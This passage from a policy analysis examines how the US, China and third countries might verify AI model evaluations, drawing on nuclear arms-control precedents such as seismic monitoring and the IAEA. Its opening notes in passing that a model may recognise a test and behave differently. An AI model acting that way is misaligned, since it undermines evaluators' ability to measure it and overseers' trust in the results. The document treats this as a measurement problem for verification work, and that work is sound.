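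AI evaluators also lack a standard unit like the kilogram. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium in any country as roughly enough for a bomb, but Claude Fable 5's score on one science test depended heavily on how the testers counted refusals. A model may also recognise a test and behave differently, whereas plutonium gives off the same radiation whoever is measuring it.

Nuclear measurements were sometimes disputed too. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, and American experts argued for years over whether Soviet tests had exceeded the limit. Van der Vink and Paine describe how opponents of a full test ban misrepresented the uncertainty in seismic estimates and then called it a fatal flaw. In 1988 each superpower measured an explosion at the other's test site, which let both calibrate their methods. Joint tests of published models by several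 countries' AI institutes serve a similar purpose. They can bring scores closer together, but agreeing on which score makes a model dangerous will probably take much longer.

Arms-control verification already covers private companies, so the objection that it concerns states while AI belongs to companies is the weakest. The factory in Magna belonged to Hercules, a private company, and the IAEA inspects privately owned nuclear plants. The test-ban treaty requires each state to stop people and companies on its territory from doing what the treaty forbids. Private groups have also acted before governments. *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project* (Cochran, 1987) describes how an American environmental organisation reached its own agreement with Soviet scientists in May 1986 to demonstrate seismic monitoring inside the Soviet Union. Google's double-blind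 test with Singapore's institute is a comparable first step. But Soviet inspectors could work at the gate of the Magna factory because the US government had agreed to let them, and without a treaty A depends on the developer's goodwill.

### Two readings of the nuclear record

Baker (2023) argues in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems of verifying AI agreements would be no worse than those that nuclear arms control managed. That preparation includes developing secure, affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and building an incomplete verification system early so that governments can close the gaps quickly once they have the political will. His argument concerns AI development on thousands of specialised chips, the part of AI that most resembles a missile programme.

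Sceptics can point to the same history. Authenticating seismic data took Sandia nearly two decades, and the treaty meant to use such data has still not entered into force. The Trilateral Initiative produced working designs but led to no inspections. Nuclear arms control also has no good counterpart to finished models, which need only a few GPUs to run.

Baker's case seems stronger for large training runs, and the sceptics' for finished models. A's 400-question test falls between the two. It doesn't require counting every chip in the world, and hashes and mathematical proofs can do some jobs better than seals and neutron beams. But A would be asking for a measurement of a secret object, made in the owner's country with equipment that both sides had reason to trust. The nuclear powers never granted each other that in a treaty.

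## Proposals for joint and third-country verification

Attestation, proofs and power meters produce evidence, but somebody has to own the machines, choose the questions and rule on disputed results. To test a model from country B, country A could leave those jobs to auditors in B, share them with B, ask a third country to do them, or help run a joint facility.

| Arrangement | Who could cheat | Who could spy | Who could walk out |
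| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A accepts B's audits | The developer, or an auditor that depends on it | B, if A contributes secret questions | The developer or B |
| A and B check each other | Each state on its own territory | Inspectors from either state | Either state |
| A third country checks | The third country, under pressure from an ally | The third country, for itself or an ally | The third country, or B by refusing it entry |
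| A and B run a facility together | Guards from both sides acting together, or the chip vendor | Anyone who gets a hidden device into the building | Either partner, or the state where the building stands |

### Accepting B's own audits

It would cost A almost nothing to read audits that others have paid for, and more of these audits should soon exist. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have each agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. By the same date, each company is to form an internal safety monitoring team and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim for an independent board committee to have met by then to review compliance.

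The pledges add dates to an accord from September, but they are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president, at the accord's launch, praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. A company that missed a deadline would probably face no penalty.

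Each company also hires its own auditor. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that safety claims still rely entirely on evaluations by the companies or by vendors they select. "Entirely" is too strong, since AISI and CAISI run their own tests, but the December pledges will add more auditors chosen by the companies. Auditors may also depend on the company for computing power. Stan's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that the evaluator METR investigated a hack of Hugging Face using $400,000 worth of tokens, on credits that OpenAI paid for. California has passed a bill, SB 813, to certify independent verifiers by 2028. Certification may reduce conflicts of interest, but the bill gives A no say in the standards.

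Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the White House task force that agreed on the dates. His office oversees the agencies that use section 702, so A would be unwise to give its 400 questions to an American auditor.

Regulators in other industries accept foreign inspections. Since 2019 the EU and the United States have relied on each other's inspections of many medicine factories, but only after each had assessed the other's inspectors. Aviation regulators rely heavily on the manufacturer's home regulator. After two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, investigators found that the US regulator had left much of the safety checking to Boeing's staff. China grounded the plane before the United States did, and the European regulator carried out its own review before letting it fly again. AI has no agreed standards or record of reliable inspectors, so A has less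 reason to defer than the European regulator had to defer to the US one.

An American auditor could still tell A things that A can't find out for itself, because a developer may show an auditor under contract far more than it would show a foreign ministry. A should ask for the hash of the weights, the settings, the depth of access and separate results for each type of question, and should ask to repeat a sample of the test in an enclave. A would still need to run its own tests for local risks, as Singapore did with Gemini.

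Washington would have similar doubts about a Chinese audit. *Local detours on a narrow path*, an essay on how AI treaties might fail, warns that Chinese regulators can lack the independence, power or incentives to enforce even national law consistently. It considers true independence unrealistic in China, but competence, transparency and oversight achievable. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues for replicable third-party tests, tamper-evident records and cryptographic proofs. Such an audit would require much less trust from a foreign reader than a regulator's word would.

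A competitor might be a stricter auditor than a hired firm. *AISN #82* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models. Rival states will probably find such a deal harder to reach than two companies under the same courts.

### Checks between the United States and China

On 24 November 2026, twelve Chinese and Western researchers published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026), a paper on how the US and China might check each other's AI safety commitments. It examines how to turn a broad goal into a concrete claim that the other side can check. "We test our models for biological risks" is too vague. A checkable version might be that a model whose weights had a certain hash scored below 30% on an agreed set of questions, on a machine that both sides had inspected.

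Shih and colleagues discuss verification based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. To check the claim about the 30% score, inspectors could watch the run and interview staff. A signed record or a zero-knowledge proof could show that those weights gave those answers. Network taps and power meters might help detect a second, undeclared model in the same building. Combining the three approaches makes sense because a rival may refuse inspectors access, proofs cover only declared work, and meters are imprecise. Shih and colleagues caution that the mechanisms vary in maturity and need more research, testing, and discussion with public authorities and industry.

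Neither country would trust a measuring device that the other had designed alone, so designing it jointly would help, as it did with the British and Norwegian information barrier. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, found that verification mechanisms and shared protocols are among the more suitable areas for cooperation between rivals. One precedent they cite is the 1988 experiment in which the United States and the Soviet Union measured each other's nuclear explosions.

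Export controls needn't prevent joint experiments. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Nvidia's H200 was the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Researchers used the same chip for the sealed test of GLM-5.1 and the first power-cable measurements. GLM-5.1's weights are public, so neither side would have to share anything secret. But the Commerce Department had just tightened its rules again, including for overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. American researchers might need legal advice before sharing even a test rig.

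The US and China have agreed to much less than mutual verification. After President Xi's visit to Washington in September, both governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". Neither passage mentions verification. Two days before the presidents met again in November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that the public statements didn't specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

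Bessent also said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that in September Trump had been reluctant to accept new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the US lead. When the presidents met in Shenzhen in November, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Bessent described no way to check this, and doing so would be very hard because a missile looks the same whether or not an officer approved the launch.

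China's public position is warmer. It called the dialogue an "important pathway", according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by MIRI, an American institute that wants an international halt to superintelligence, quotes Xi's call for "a consensus-based global governance framework" and for technological monitoring and early warning systems. Xi's words are compatible with inspections but don't commit China to them, since monitoring could just as easily mean Chinese officials watching Chinese companies.

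### A third country as verifier

The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust*, published by the Sydney think tank in September 2026, argues that Australia should help to build verification because it has no leading AI developer to favour and no advanced programme that stolen secrets would improve. A verifier with its own frontier companies could go easy on them, or use an inspection to learn a rival's methods. Australia also has diplomatic experience. In 1996, when one state could block the nuclear test-ban treaty by withholding consensus, Australia took the text directly to the UN General Assembly. It now hosts 21 of the treaty's monitoring facilities, the third most of any country.

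The Lowy Institute concedes that Beijing and Washington are unlikely to trust Australia equally because of its alliance with the United States. It therefore proposes that Australia contribute to a multilateral body, which is more realistic than acting as sole referee. Australia shares intelligence closely with the United States and is one of only two countries that have a CLOUD Act agreement with it, so China would have to assume that anything an Australian inspector learned in Hangzhou could reach Washington.

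Australia would also have to build the capacity. Its safeguards office verifies nuclear and chemical commitments, while its AI Safety Institute tests models but has no explicit verification mandate, and nothing connects the two. The institute's funding is A$29.9 million over four years, about US$5 million a year. About a dozen inquiries the size of METR's would use up a year's budget on tokens alone. The Lowy Institute wants the government to fund a research programme shaped by both bodies and open to universities, start-ups and data-centre operators. Australia has 160 data centres and 90 more in development, so researchers could test power monitoring in working facilities, which wasn't possible in the 2026 studies. That seems the strongest part of the proposal, because it would be useful whoever eventually did the verifying.

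Britain has a much more experienced institute but a weaker claim to neutrality. Google DeepMind is based in London, and AISI depends on American developers for access. Kendall, the technology secretary, said that working with other middle powers shouldn't be seen as weakening Britain's "deep, close and enduring relationship" with the United States. Reuters noted that five American cloud companies control about 70% of the world's AI computing power. Britain planned to publish best practice on evaluation, which would help other institutes. But a group of Britain, France, Germany and Canada would consist entirely of American allies.

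Each side could choose some of the verifiers, as in the 1953 Korean armistice, which set up a commission to check that neither side brought new weapons into Korea. The UN side nominated Sweden and Switzerland, and the northern side nominated Poland and Czechoslovakia. The four members often disagreed, and in 1956 the UN Command ended inspections in the South, complaining that the North was evading them. A panel verifying AI evaluations could probably avoid some of these disagreements by agreeing in advance on the questions, scoring code and tolerance for error. It would still need a rule for tied votes, and it couldn't stop a host from denying it access.

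### A jointly run facility

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by scientists who advise the UN, proposes neutral data centres that the parties would build and physically secure together. The brief warns that confidential computing alone is unlikely to withstand every state-level attack. A shared building deals with that weakness by keeping each state's agents away from the machines unless the other's are watching. For A's 400 questions, it could work like this:

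1. A and B order more servers than they need and choose one at random, so neither knows in advance which to tamper with.
2. Guards from both states watch the room, and nobody enters without someone from the other side.
3. The developer brings its encrypted weights and A brings its encrypted questions. The room has no outside connection.
4. Both sides approve the program, which releases only the agreed results.
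5. Both sides watch while staff destroy the server's storage.

The developer keeps its own copy of the weights, but the last step still protects it because its only concern is whether A has made a copy. The guards could also reduce reliance on the chip vendor. If both sides load the software themselves and watch the machine throughout, they don't need an attestation to learn what is running. A backdoor in the chip could still alter a score, but without an outside connection it would have difficulty sending anything to B.

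The facility needn't be large. GLM-5.1 ran on eight GPUs, which would cost $240,000 at $30,000 each. Keeping two guards from each state on duty around the clock would take about 20 people, so wages would exceed the cost of the chips within months. Choosing a location is harder, because B could seize A's questions if the room were in B, A could seize the weights if it were in A, and a third country could take both. A treaty like Estonia's with Luxembourg would make a raid illegal but not impossible. The facility also wouldn't show which model the developer sold to the public afterwards.

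A permanent international body could do more than run single tests. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a system in which developers would notify their government or an international body before training a very capable model, and cloud companies would check the notification before supplying computing power. The system would initially cover only large training runs. A developer could evade it by renting machines in a country outside the system. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) go much further and propose an agreement, with verification at its center, in which the United States and China would lead a group of states in limiting both the size of training runs and hazardous research.

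*Local detours on a narrow path* points out that the IAEA already inspects Chinese nuclear sites alongside two national agencies. However, China chooses which civilian plants to offer for inspection and keeps its weapons sites closed. International inspections can also be used for spying. In 1999 American officials told newspapers that US intelligence had used a UN inspection team in Iraq to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications. A body that tested secret models would need strict rules on what its staff could carry in and out, and a way to investigate its own inspectors.

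By December 2026 nobody had publicly announced a neutral data centre of this kind. The alternative is to build verification into chips, but experts disagree about how feasible that would be between rival states. The UN brief reports estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

### Research first, or political will?

Supporters of verification research argue that governments won't accept limits they can't check. When US Vice President Vance was asked about pausing dangerous AI development, for example, he said he didn't know, because China might not pause too (quoted in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*). Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* argues that the right tools would let both countries slow down without naive trust, though Amodo builds such tools and would benefit from demand for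 them. A Lawfare article makes a similar case for cryptographic methods that show a rival the result of a calculation but not the data behind it.

Work on verification is better started early, because new chip features take years to reach enough data centres. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the US-China dialogue be used to prepare verification measures now and that national AI institutes build the technical capacity together. It presents this as a way to keep an option open, so its case doesn't depend on a treaty being likely.

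Others think politics is the tighter constraint. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, doubts that binding agreements are possible now and proposes that the two countries work on safety in parallel. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want the dialogue to remain a modest exchange of technical practice that excludes export controls and open-source policy. Even Koopmanschap and Barten, who study the technical side, acknowledge that legal, commercial and sovereignty problems may stop an agreement before technical limits do. They do not address how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, or what would happen after someone detected a violation.

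The American statements support both views. Better verification would address Vance's worry about a secret Chinese programme, but not Trump's wish to stay ahead, since a verified limit would bind the United States too. The September and November agreements also show that the two governments can reach modest understandings without any means of checking them. Research can supply the tools for verification, but a binding limit on training would probably also require a change of mind in Washington.

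So far, philanthropic groups and small companies appear to be doing much of the work. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers that FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety hosted in May. The organisers offered quick research grants, the funder Coefficient Giving was running an incubator for new organisations, and Amodo, Lucid Computing and RAND were hiring people to build prototypes. Some of this research will probably continue without a treaty, because companies have their own uses for it. Anthropic, for example, has committed to building a prototype that ties each answer to a specific set of weights. A company could use such a system to catch an insider tampering with its model, and country A could use it to find out which model answered its questions.
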